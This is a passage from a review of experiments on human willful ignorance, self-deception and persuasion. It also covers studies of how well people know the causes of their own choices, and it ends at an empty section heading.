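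Some of the variation has an obvious cause. People avoid information less when it is cheaper to get or when fairness requires a smaller sacrifice, and they avoid it more under time pressure. Other differences come from details that are not part of any model of self-image. In an experiment by Grossman, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to look, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it. In another experiment, asking about the information and the money on separate screens greatly reduced ignorance, but two versions of an earlier experiment that differed in the same way had nearly identical rates of ignorance. Grossman and Hua also report that small wording changes had large effects in pilot studies, and that studies with Norwegian samples, with donations and in settings based on trust found no effect.

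One of the patterns they describe fits the self-image model poorly. They consider ignorance less morally wrong when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone, which should make ignorance more attractive. But in the numerical example given earlier, people avoid looking when the sacrifice is very likely to help. Grossman and Hua cite other research that fits the example better, in which people sought more information when it was less likely to strengthen their sense of obligation.

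Avoidance is common in such games, but we can't tell from these results how common it is elsewhere. Most of the studies used university students at computers, and the rest relied heavily on online workers. Participants usually dealt with strangers over small sums. If moving a question to another screen can change the rate substantially, the 40 per cent found in these experiments can't be taken as an estimate of how many people avoid uncomfortable facts in ordinary life.

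### Excuses, indifference and inattention

A dictator who doesn't click to find out which version she is playing may want an excuse to keep the extra dollar, but she may also be bored or confused. Choosing $6 doesn't show which of these is true. Without knowing the version, she can expect either option to give the recipient $3 on average, so even someone who cared a great deal about the recipient would have no reason to turn down the extra dollar. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) therefore object to treating the selfish choices of ignorant participants as evidence that they wanted to be selfish.

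The meta-analysis also includes a comparison that avoids this objection. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Vu reports that 55 per cent of participants chose altruistically when experimenters told them about the consequences. Those who opted to find out were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically. If distraction and confusion were the only causes of ignorance, generous and selfish people should have been equally likely to find out, and the two rates should have been the same. Vu infers that some people stayed ignorant at least partly to have an excuse.

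The comparison shows that people who look differ from people who don't. But a selfish person may skip the information because it wouldn't change her choice, not to give herself an excuse. To see how much this could explain, suppose that in an invented population of 100 people, 55 would be generous if told the facts and 45 would not. About a third of each group (18 and 15 people) don't look because they aren't paying attention. Another 7 of the selfish people don't look because they would take the money anyway.

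Forty people stay ignorant. Of the 60 who look, 37 are generous, which is 62 per cent, or 7 points more than 55 per cent. Altruistic choices fall from 55 to 37, slightly more than the drop in the meta-analysis. The population comes close to all the main averages although nobody in it wants an excuse. Excuse-seeking could produce the same averages, so researchers need other evidence to tell the explanations apart.

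Experiments by Grossman and van der Weele suggest that indifference and inattention don't fully explain why people avoid information. Many participants looked at the information only after making their decision. An indifferent person would have no more reason to look afterwards than before, and there is no obvious reason for inattention to end as soon as the decision is made. Some participants also paid to stay ignorant, which neither indifference nor inattention explains. Grossman and Hua add that when ignorance is the default, people readily choose to learn the information if ignorance no longer serves as an excuse for a selfish choice.

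Another possible explanation for these findings is that some people dislike choosing between competing goods, whoever benefits. A dictator who doesn't look has an easy decision, because $6 is better than $5 and she knows of no reason to take the $5. If she looks and finds a conflict, she has to weigh an extra dollar for herself against four more for the recipient. Someone who wanted to avoid this choice would also look only after deciding, and might pay to do so.

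Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information avoidance and image concerns*, tested how much avoidance remains when a person's image is not at stake. They gave different groups of participants similar decisions with and without a selfish option, and concluded that image concerns explain some avoidance but much less than one might have expected. Tho Pesch and colleagues put the same people through several kinds of decision, so that they could see who avoided information in which. They recruited 878 online workers, who made eight decisions over ten days. The three kinds of decision that bear on this question were:

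- between money for oneself and money for a charity
- between a fair division and a larger total for two charities
- between two donations to a charity, one of which was larger, while another charity's donation stayed the same

Each decision had a version with full information and a version in which one charity's payments stayed hidden unless the participant asked to see them. The table shows how many people left them hidden and how far choices moved towards the option that ignorance favoured. In the last row, the move is towards the smaller donation instead.

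| Decision | Stayed ignorant | Shift in choices |
|---|---|---|
| Self or charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Fairness or a larger total | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Larger or smaller donation | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

People avoided information almost as often when they had nothing to gain as when their own money was involved. The rate was 22.5 per cent when their own money was involved and 2.1 percentage points lower when they had nothing to gain. In the simplest calculation, self-image explains only this difference, or about 9 per cent of the ignorance in the decision about their own money.

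The records of individual participants suggest a higher figure. Of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, 41 per cent chose to see the information in both of the other decisions. About half of this group, or 21 per cent of all those who had stayed ignorant, gave to the charity when they were fully informed but kept the money when they could avoid the information, as people seeking an excuse would. Most of the rest kept the money in both cases, perhaps because the information was irrelevant to them.

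Even 21 per cent may be too low, because the classification treats a person who never looked as inattentive, although she could have been bored when choosing between charities and glad of an excuse when the choice affected her. People who ignored the larger donation also scored lower on honesty and proneness to guilt, which would be unexpected if they were merely distracted. Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues argue in *Willful inattention* that wanting to avoid information can itself reduce how much attention people pay to it, in which case excuse-seeking and inattention overlap.

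Chance, however, may make the estimate too high. Each participant made each decision once, and about 3 per cent gave when they could have stayed ignorant but kept the money when they had full information. If these people switched at random, some of the 17 per cent who switched in the expected direction probably did too.

The people who gave only with full information were moderately prosocial by a standard measure, scoring between consistent givers and people who always kept the money. This fits the self-image model, in which mildly altruistic people avoid the information. But the measure consists of decisions about dividing money, as tho Pesch herself notes in her dissertation, *Understanding moral wiggle room* (2023). Someone who gives in one such game and not in another could score in the middle almost by definition.

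*Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* reports that hiding the partner's payments raised selfish choices by about 32 percentage points when the partner supported the same party and by about 21 when the partner supported the other one. The larger increase need not mean that people use an excuse most where they would otherwise feel most obliged. About two-thirds of participants stayed ignorant whoever the partner was, and people were more generous to their own side to begin with, so the same amount of ignorance, whatever its cause, would reduce generosity more toward that side.

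### Avoiding facts about one's own lunch

People also avoid information when nobody else's welfare is at stake. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* includes an experiment with 148 people in the Stockholm area who came to fill in a survey over lunch. They could choose chicken with bulgur or roast beef with glass noodles. One meal contained 900 calories and the other 490, but an earlier trial group could not tell which was which.

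After the participants had chosen one of two meals, the experimenters told 55 of them how many calories each meal contained. The other 93 picked up one of two folded sheets of paper, knowing that only the sheet on the right contained this information. Fifty-four of them, or 58 per cent, picked the sheet without it. Everyone could then change meals, and the experimenters weighed the leftovers to work out how much each person had eaten.

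The figures that matter most come from people who had first chosen the chicken, which was the 900-calorie meal.

| People who first chose the 900-calorie meal | Number | Average calories eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Told the calorie content | 36 | 558 |
| Free to find out or not | 56 | 676 |
| – those who found out | 27 | 546 |
| – those who did not | 29 | 798 |

Merely being free not to know raised consumption by 118 calories. Indifference to calories is a poor explanation of why 29 people declined the information. It could account for the last row alone, since people who don't care about calories would neither look them up nor avoid them, but the other rows count against it. If the two groups were alike to begin with, and finding out has the same effect as being told, then these 29 people would have eaten about 569 calories if the experimenters had told them, because averaging that with 546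 for the other 27 gives 558. They would have responded to the information almost as strongly as the people who wanted it.

Inattention doesn't explain the result well either, since both sheets of paper took the same effort to pick up. But when people decided whether to look, they had no reason to expect that they could change meals. As far as they knew, the information could only affect how much of their lunch they ate and how much they enjoyed it. They may have wanted to avoid bad news about a choice they had already made, which is a slightly different motive from wanting permission to overeat.

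*Strategic Self-Ignorance* also predicts that people with a stronger present bias will avoid information more, but the evidence for this is weak. Present bias was measured with hypothetical questions about money now or later, and on average people showed none. The predicted relationship appeared only after the researchers dropped five extreme values from 79. Women were much less likely than men to stay ignorant, although earlier research had found that women feel guiltier about unhealthy food. The model can explain this, because someone very sensitive to guilt may prefer to find out and eat less. But it could also have explained the opposite result, so this finding hardly tests the model.

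### Helping without checking the cost

In the experiments so far, ignorance mostly makes people behave worse by their own standards. The envelope game predicts that it can also make them more trustworthy, if others can see them decline to learn how much they would lose by helping.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. One participant could help another person at a personal cost, and could check the exact cost first. A second participant then decided how much money to entrust to the first, who decided how much of it to return. In one condition, the second participant learned whether the first had checked the cost, and in the other, only whether the first had helped.

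People were more likely to help without checking the cost when others would know whether they had checked. Those who helped without checking were also trusted more than those who checked and then helped, and they deserved this trust, since they returned more of the money entrusted to them. A second experiment measured how long people thought about the cost instead of whether they checked it, with similar results.

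Not checking saves just as much effort in private, so the effect of an audience suggests that people sometimes avoid checking for the sake of their reputation. The amounts of money participants sent back fit the signalling version of the envelope game particularly well. The cost of helping no longer mattered when they chose these amounts, so not knowing it could not have committed them to being fair. Instead, not checking revealed something about the kind of people they were.

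However, the experimenters met the observability condition themselves by telling the second participant who had checked or how long they had taken. Their results show what people do with this information when they have it, but not whether they can get it in everyday life. The results also don't show that the helpers were unaware of wanting to make a good impression, since someone who checks less when others are watching may know why.

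Even without such an audience, some people avoid learning what generosity would cost them. Grossman and Hua describe two studies, one by Moradi and one by Kandul and Ritov, in which participants left their own payments hidden, apparently to make sure they would be generous. These participants seem to act like the helper who keeps the envelope closed, except that the partner is their own later self. Grossman and Hua call the behaviour rare and fragile, because small changes in wording or incentives often make it disappear.

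Observers judge ignorance differently when it concerns harm to others. In an experiment covered by the same review, Bartling, Engl and Weber found that people who chose not to know could still escape some of the blame for a selfish choice. Such ignorance can therefore reduce punishment, whereas ignorance of one's own losses can earn trust. This resembles the lighter punishment that von Hippel and Trivers expect for self-deceivers, except that these people had deceived nobody about their aims.

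### From consequences to motives

A dictator who doesn't press the button doesn't know what the recipient will get, but she may know that she wants the $6 and would rather not find out how taking it affects the recipient. Larson and Capra asked the recipients in their experiment to imagine why a dictator would open the uninformative folder. One wrote that the decision would then be easier, and another that the dictator would want to make as much money as possible and "remain blind" to the effect on the other person. Larson and Capra did not ask the dictators, who might have given the same answers.

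The experiments support a conclusion about motives only when combined with the self-image model, which assumes that people don't know how much they care about others. If the model best explains the results, they are indirect evidence that people are unsure of their own motives.

Alternatively, a person who knows she is selfish may avoid the facts to spare herself guilt, or because she worries about what others will think. Tho Pesch points out that concern for one's self-image is hard to separate from concern for one's reputation. She cites an experiment by Grossman that found evidence of concern for reputation but not for self-image, while other researchers take avoidance under complete anonymity as proof that self-image matters. Anonymity may not settle the question, since people who have learned to protect their reputation in daily life could keep the habit in a laboratory where nobody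 can identify them.

A motive already influences the person who has it, so failing to recognize it is more like dealing with unwelcome information that can't be avoided than like declining to open a folder. The review *Partial ignorance* proposes that people faced with such information limit their exposure to it, look for information that contradicts it, or interpret it in a way that suits them. Someone could treat signs of her own motives in the same way. If she looks up the consequences only after she has taken the money, she might not dwell on that fact, or she might put it down to having been in a hurry. The proposal makes this plausible, but it concerns information about the outside world, and the experiments described here did not test whether people do the same with evidence about their motives.

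Someone who gave to charity when fully informed, but kept the money without looking when looking was optional, could truthfully say that she would have given if she had known. That would not explain why she hadn't looked. Tho Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from patterns of choices, so their results, like those of the Princeton experiment, cannot show whether anyone was ignorant of a motive.

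## Experiments on whether self-deception makes people more persuasive

Trivers proposes that self-deception helps people mislead others. If so, people should believe a claim more strongly when they expect to gain by persuading others of it, and the stronger belief should make them more persuasive. Experimenters have to test these two effects separately because either could occur without the other. A job applicant might talk herself into confidence before an interview and still impress nobody, or she might impress the interviewers with confidence she already had.

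### Expecting to persuade someone

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested both links with 288 participants in Munich. Each participant competed against three anonymous others to solve 15 puzzles from an intelligence test in ten minutes. Half of the participants, the contestants, then learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing people in short face-to-face meetings that they had been among the top two in their group of four. The control group heard nothing about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two.

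The experimenters paid participants for accuracy to encourage them to state what they really believed. Each participant named the chance of winning at which she would value a lottery ticket as much as a bet that she was in the top two. Both had a €3 prize. The computer then drew a probability at random. If it was higher than the one she had named, she got a ticket with that chance of winning, and otherwise she got the bet. Suppose she thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of being in the top two but claims 80. If the computer draws 70, she gets the bet, which she thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, although an honest answer would have got her a ticket with a 70 per cent chance.

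On average, contestants put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0 per cent, and the control group put theirs at 57.8 per cent. The difference is only just statistically significant (P = 0.049), meaning that if there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in 20. The significance also depends on one member of the control group, who answered 5 per cent. Without that answer, the control group's average rises only to 58.2 per cent, but the difference is no longer significant. Schwardmann and van der Weele doubt that they should exclude this participant, who was in fact not in the top two.

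Their follow-up experiment with 400 people provides better evidence. Those who knew they would have a chance to persuade others averaged 60.8 per cent, and the rest averaged 54.4 per cent (P = 0.006). Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for other reasons why people might inflate their beliefs, such as wanting to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy looking forward to a good result or to seem consistent to the experimenter. They found no evidence for any of these, but suggestive evidence that people wanted to be persuasive.

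Exactly half of the participants were in the top two of their group, so accurate answers would have averaged 50 per cent. In the first experiment, the control group, which had nobody to persuade, was overconfident by 7.8 points, and expecting the meetings added another 4.2. In the follow-up, the figures were 4.4 and 6.4. Expecting to persuade someone therefore accounts for roughly a third to three-fifths of the contestants' overconfidence. The rest has other causes, or comes from habits people bring to the laboratory.

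Paying for accuracy does little to discourage bluffing. If the computer is equally likely to draw any probability, someone who believes 57.8 per cent and says 62.0 loses about a quarter of a cent on average. A contestant could therefore knowingly exaggerate at almost no cost, perhaps to practise appearing confident before her meetings. The answers are credible more because they were private than because they were paid for. The experimenters stressed that nobody else would see a contestant's answer, so she had little reason to exaggerate.

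### Whether confidence persuades

Confident people may also be more outgoing or better looking, so their success does not show what confidence itself does. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore changed people's confidence at random. Before the meetings, a computer showed each contestant a ball drawn from one of two virtual urns. Her urn contained 15 black balls and 5 red ones if she was in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red if she was not.

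A black ball was good news, but any ball had a one in four chance of being the wrong colour. By the rules of probability, a contestant who had put her chance at 60 per cent should raise it to 82 after a black ball and lower it to 33 after a red one. Two people who had done equally well could therefore go into their meetings with very different beliefs, purely by luck.

Members of the control group now acted as employers. Each contestant sat opposite four employers in turn and told each one, in a single sentence, her chance of being in the top two. She could give any number she liked. The employer then had a few seconds to study her face and posture. Employers earned more if they judged correctly who was in the top two, and a contestant earned the €15 if an employer chosen at random had rated her among the best two of the four.

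Employers rated contestants with a black ball 5.7 points higher on average than those with a red ball, controlling for whether the contestant was in the top two. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's rating by 0.32 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). More confident contestants also claimed higher numbers, but this explains only part of the effect. Among contestants who claimed the same number, each extra percentage point of confidence still raised the rating by 0.29 points.

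Trivers's theory would explain this last result, because less confident contestants had to exaggerate more to claim the same number, and employers may have noticed the exaggeration. But these contestants were also more likely to have just received bad news, so they may have looked dejected rather than dishonest.

Multiplying the two effects gives a rough estimate of how much self-deception could help. If expecting a meeting raises a contestant's confidence by 4.2 points, and each of those points raises her rating by 0.32 points, her rating goes up by 1.3 points. With the larger effect in the follow-up, it would go up by 2.0 points. Either gain would win her the €15 only in a close contest.

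Even this calculation assumes that confidence from self-deception persuades others as well as confidence from good news. A contestant who drew a black ball had real evidence that she had done well, so she was not deceiving herself. The experiment shows that private belief can affect an audience, but it did not compare self-deceivers with honest people who were equally confident.

### Employers who had learned to spot lies

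If sincere belief helps because it removes the signs of lying, it should help most with an audience that knows those signs. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in a third of their sessions by having employers first spend three minutes reading about four signs of lying: fidgeting, touching the face, breathing fast and facial expressions that do not match the speaker's words. The contestants did not know about this. The table shows how much each factor changed an employer's rating when the others stayed the same.

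| Factor | Untrained employers | Trained employers |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of private confidence | 0.290 (P = 0.028) | −0.252 (P = 0.160) |
| One more point in the number claimed | 0.284 (P = 0.002) | 0.518 (P = 0.001) |
| Being in the top two | −1.9 (P = 0.687) | 13.8 (P = 0.002) |

For employers trained to recognise lies, the estimated effect of confidence was slightly negative but not significantly different from zero. These employers also seemed able to tell who had really done well, which is strange because recognising lies is not the same as recognising intelligence.

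The likely explanation is that, by chance, very few contestants in these sessions drew a ball of the wrong colour. Confidence and ability therefore nearly always went together, and the analysis could hardly separate them. Schwardmann and van der Weele report the result for completeness and say it is difficult to interpret.

This result leaves Trivers's theory without evidence on the point that distinguishes it from simpler accounts, though it does not refute the theory. Employers might favour confident people only because confidence is usually a sign of ability, in which case confidence would help candidates even if liars never showed any sign of lying. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to repeat the treatment with enough misleading balls and show that confidence matters more when the audience is better at catching liars.

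### Looking for favourable evidence

People can also change their beliefs by choosing what to look at. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid people to persuade someone else of a particular conclusion and measured how they handled the available information. These people favoured information that supported the conclusion, came to believe it and were then more persuasive. These are all the steps that Trivers's theory requires. However, the researchers measured the bias rather than assigning it at random, so people who cared more about the task may have both looked harder for favourable facts and argued better.

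In *Strategically delusional* (2019), Soldà, Ke and colleagues had 600 online workers take a 30-question general knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince readers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own scores, with a reward for accuracy. The other half estimated their scores first, without knowing they would have to write an essay. Some people in each half could pick ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly.

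On average, both halves underestimated their own scores. The people who began with the essay did so by 0.60 questions and the others by 1.42, a difference of 0.82. On this measure, having to persuade others made people's estimates higher and more accurate. The results look more like self-deception when participants compared themselves with one another. The essay-first half overestimated the share of people they had beaten by 23 percentage points, and the other half overestimated it by 19.

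People who began with the essay had answered 80 per cent of their ten chosen questions correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the other half. This difference came almost entirely from the other half, who chose questions on which they had scored 12 points lower than on the whole test, presumably because they wanted to be accurate and checked the answers they were unsure about. The essay-first group's results on their chosen questions almost exactly matched their results on the whole test, so the difference does not show that persuaders look for good news.

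Soldà and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory. This time, those who began with the essay chose a flattering set of questions, on which their results were 12 points better than their overall results. Soldà and colleagues also expected the essay to raise confidence most among people who could choose their own feedback, because choice gives people more room to mislead themselves. They found no clear evidence of this.

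Soldà and colleagues found mixed evidence that confidence persuades. They estimate that each extra question a participant believed she had answered correctly raised the readers' guess by 0.79 questions online and 0.51 in the laboratory. The laboratory estimate and the combined estimate of 0.63 are statistically significant, but the online estimate is not. All three depend on the assumption that the order of the tasks affected the essays only through the writers' confidence, which Soldà and colleagues call restrictive. The assumption would fail if, for instance, a writer chose easy questions so that she could quote the results in her essay, which would make it more convincing whatever she believed.

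This experiment also differs from the Munich one in that the people who began with the essay estimated their scores only after writing it, whereas the Munich contestants stated their beliefs before they had tried to persuade anyone. Writing the essay may have changed people's minds by making them dwell on the questions they had found easy.

### Debaters who argue for a side they did not choose

Student debating competitions provide a natural test of the first link because organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions. After learning their side, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, then answered three kinds of question, each with money at stake.

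Debaters estimated the chance that a factual claim relevant to their motion was true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, the claim was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Debaters also estimated the chance that one side would win most of the parallel debates on the same motion, excluding their own. Finally, they divided a donation between a neutral charity and one that campaigned on the subject.

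Before they knew their sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and by 5.9 points on which side would win in other debates, with each group leaning towards its own side. Their donations hardly differed. After an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, the gap on the facts had shrunk only to about 5 points, and the gap on who would win had grown to about 8.

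In two of the competitions, the researchers varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50, and the larger prize did not noticeably reduce the bias on facts. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem, because even with the larger prize, pretending would have lost a debater very little money. Under the payment rule, a debater whose answer differs from her real belief by d lowers her chance of the prize by d². If each side's answers moved 3.6 percentage points from what it would otherwise have believed, a debater who was only pretending would lose 0.036² × €50, or about 6 cents, on average.

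The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that researchers may have chosen especially divisive topics for the laboratory, and that journals may have favoured striking results. They know of only one exact replication among these studies. The original was a 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues on a mock lawsuit. People who knew which party they would represent before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than people who found out afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019 and found an effect about half as large.

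The debaters' results support the first link but do not fit Trivers's explanation of it especially well. The judges know that the organisers assigned the sides, so a debater has little to gain by seeming sincere. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the bias to preparation, because debaters think up more arguments for their own side and then fail to correct for the imbalance. People could make this mistake even if it did not help them persuade anyone, as Mercier's by-product account would predict.

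Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit the side they had to argue got higher scores from the judges. Belief may have made them more convincing, or they may have known better arguments for a position they already held. More successful debaters showed less bias about facts than others, which would be surprising if this bias helped much in winning. They were no less biased about which side would win.

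### Effort and sweating

In *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure whether self-deceivers avoid the strain of lying, which none of these earlier experiments had done. They gave 83 students two general knowledge tests. One group, the self-deceivers, saw the answers printed below the first test and then predicted their scores on a second test that had no answers. A second group, the deceivers, could also see answers and later marked their own papers, after being told that nobody would check them. A control group never saw any answers.

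Afterwards, everyone rated how demanding the experience had been. The average was 62.0 for the deceivers, 33.8 for the self-deceivers and 28.6 for the control group. The groups did different tasks, so these ratings don't establish that self-deception saves the effort of lying. The deceivers also had to mark and add up their answers, with an opportunity to cheat, while the self-deceivers only made a prediction that was too high. To show that believing a lie makes it easier to tell, an experiment would need both groups to tell the same lie to the same listener.

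In *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues, 2026), 32 participants solved sets of logic problems. After each set, a computer told them that they were certainly among the best, certainly among the worst, or probably one or the other. This feedback was random, though the participants did not know it. Whatever feedback they received, they then had to convince a supposed expert in lie detection that they were among the best, and could only answer "yes" to her questions. The researchers measured how well participants' skin conducted electricity, which increases with sweating.

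The skin response was largest when people made a claim that contradicted definite feedback. Romano Cappi and colleagues' estimates imply that it was about 44 per cent larger in this case, and about 16 per cent larger when the feedback was uncertain, than when the feedback supported the claim. When people rated how convincing they had been, uncertain claims again fell between lies and truths. The muscles used for frowning and smiling showed no reliable differences.

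Romano Cappi and colleagues had expected uncertain claims to look like the truth. They suggest that uncertainty may have led participants to deceive themselves, with traces of deception remaining in the body. A simpler possibility is that people sweat more when they think their claim is more likely to be false. If so, "probably among the worst" should have produced a larger response than "probably among the best", but the researchers found no significant difference. Such a difference would be easy to miss with so few participants, though, and only 21 provided usable skin data for the lies.

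If the interpretation is right, the result only partly supports Trivers's theory, because self-deception would reduce the signs of lying without removing them. The experiment also provides little evidence about persuasion, because the researchers did not measure whether the "expert" believed anyone, and a listener cannot see a small change in skin conductance.

### How long a flattering belief lasts

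A false belief can help someone in an interview and harm her later, so it matters how quickly evidence corrects the belief. In the cheating experiments by Chance and colleagues, some participants had the answers to the first of four ten-question tests. They reported an average score of 7.9, while a control group without answers reported 4.5. The participants who had been given answers could see that the second test came without them, but they predicted an average score of 6.3 and scored 4.9. Their predictions were 0.66 too high on the third test and 0.42 too high on the fourth, where the error was no longer statistically significant.

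In a second experiment, participants also had the answers to the third test. They then overpredicted their scores on the fourth by 0.47, which was taken as evidence that self-deception had revived. But this error is hardly larger than the 0.42 that was taken to show self-deception had ended in the first experiment. The 0.47 was statistically significant and the 0.42 was not, largely because this group had 80 people in the second experiment and 36 in the first. The comparison with the control groups supports a revival somewhat more, since participants with the answers overpredicted by 0.56 more than the control group in the second experiment and by 0.25 more in the first.

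Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, used a similar method with 64 students, who took tests of 20 pictures each and judged which half of each picture contained more dots. Students who had seen the answers to the first test overpredicted their scores on the fourth by 2.9 when they received no feedback. When the researchers told them twice that they were below average, the error was 0.7 and no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, clear feedback reduced overprediction more than vague feedback did.

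The control students, who never saw any answers, overpredicted by 3.0 on the fourth test when they had no feedback, so most of the error at that stage was ordinary overconfidence rather than an effect of cheating. Every student also took the tests without feedback first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, Mercier believes overconfidence may backfire in the long run. The Munich employers met each contestant for only a few seconds, so they could not learn from experience that she exaggerated. Soldà and colleagues, however, cite a study by Murphy and colleagues that followed 894 high school boys over two school years and found that those who were overconfident about their sporting ability became more popular. But the boys' confidence was not randomly assigned, so something else may have made some boys both confident and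 popular.

### From abilities to motives

Nearly all of these experiments concern beliefs about ability or outside facts, partly because experimenters need something to check the beliefs against. A test score shows whether a contestant was in the top two, so experimenters can pay her for an accurate answer. They have no equally clear way to check why she recommended a particular investment.

False beliefs about motives may last much longer than false beliefs about ability, if beliefs about ability fade only when people get clear and repeated feedback. Liu and colleagues could tell students that their scores were below average, but nobody receives a score for her motives. Longer-lasting false beliefs would be more useful for persuading people who meet the speaker often, though none of these experiments tested this.

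One laboratory study that Schwardmann and colleagues review bears more directly on motives. Chen and Gesche (2017) offered some advisers a commission for recommending a particular asset. These advisers were about 17 percentage points more likely than advisers without a commission to choose the asset for themselves, with their own money at stake. An adviser who has chosen the asset for herself can recommend it in good faith. If a client asks for her reasons, she can describe what she likes about the asset without mentioning the commission, even though the commission may be why she likes it.

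This suggests that people can overlook a motive even when nothing in the mind is hiding it. The manager who wants her rival's department closed may look for evidence of waste, find some and become convinced that closing it would save money. When she asks herself why she supports the closure, she thinks first of the savings, which are one of her reasons. She is mistaken about her motive because she misled herself about the department.

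Chen and Gesche's result shows that the commission changed what advisers chose, but it doesn't show whether the advisers knew this. To test Trivers's claim about motives, experimenters would also have to tell only some advisers that they will need to convince a client of their impartiality, then ask all the advisers in private how much the commission influenced them. If Trivers is right, the advisers who expect to convince a client should deny the influence more often, and clients should trust them more than advisers who know about the influence and lie. Experimenters could estimate the commission's average effect by comparing advisers with and without one, but they still could not tell whether any one adviser's answer was right.

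## Studies and case reports on how well people know why they acted

Researchers usually check people's explanations of their own behaviour by changing one feature of a situation for some people but not others. If the two groups then behave differently on average, the feature caused the difference, and the researchers can see whether anyone mentions it.

### Influences that people do not mention

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this method in *Telling More Than We Can Know* to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In their view, someone explaining her own behaviour relies on a theory about what usually causes such behaviour, much as a stranger would. She is right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

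In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers they might give later. For example, Nisbett and Wilson expected the pair "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. On average, the hints raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained these answers by saying, for instance, that they liked the box or that their mothers used Tide. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason.

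Many of these explanations may have been true. Since 10 per cent of students gave the expected answers without a hint, about half of those who gave them after a hint would have done so anyway. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, they allowed for this by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whose answers the pairs had changed. The ratios for the eight expected answers ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for at least one answer, far more students reported an influence than the pairs had probably affected.

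People also report influences that had no effect. In a third study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted almost the same effect, so both groups seem to have relied on the same mistaken theory.

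Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. However, their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### How to tell strategic ignorance from lack of access

The review *Self-Knowledge* distinguishes motivational limits on self-knowledge, such as repression, from limits that arise because people can't access some of their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson tried to exclude motivational limits by choosing tasks with little bearing on self-esteem. A shopper has no reason to hide from herself that she favours items at the right-hand end of a table, so her mistake about why she chose one is evidence that people can lack access to the causes of their choices even when ignorance doesn't benefit them.

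If people's ignorance of their motives is strategic, their errors should flatter them and be more common when the truth would do more damage to their reputation. People who simply lack access to their motives should misreport harmless influences as often as shameful ones, as long as both are equally hard to notice. But people who are only guessing may also pick a respectable motive, so researchers need to vary the social stakes while keeping the influence the same.

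Uninvolved observers provide a further check. In an invented example, 30 of 100 advisers recommend an asset without a commission, and 50 recommend it with one. The commission therefore explains about 20 of the 50 recommendations, but only 5 advisers say in private that it influenced them. If observers who know about the commission also attribute about 5 recommendations to it, the advisers may be relying on a theory that everyone shares. If observers attribute 15, the advisers are missing something that outsiders can see.

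| Evidence | Expected if people only lack access | Expected if ignorance is also strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about embarrassing influences | As common as errors about harmless ones | More common |
| Effect of higher social stakes | None | More flattering errors |
| Errors by uninvolved observers | Similar to the person's own | Less flattering to the person |

Liars would produce the same pattern as people who are strategically ignorant, so researchers also need some sign of sincerity, such as an anonymous answer or a later choice that depends on what the person really believes.

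Nisbett and Wilson describe two other studies that show how the test works. Latané and Darley (1970) found that people were less likely to help someone who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure when more bystanders could hear it. Participants denied that the presence of others had influenced them, however the researchers asked. The denial is flattering, since few people want to think they ignored an emergency because others were there. But people who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. The denials could therefore come from a mistaken theory that both groups shared, although the second group may also have been protecting their self-image, since they were predicting their own behavior too.

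In the other study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and was either warm or cold. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive. The students who saw the cold version said these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike had mainly made them find the features irritating. This mistake doesn't make them look better, because disliking a man for his accent seems worse than disliking him for being rude. It therefore looks like they didn't have access to the cause of their dislike.

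### Explaining a choice one did not make

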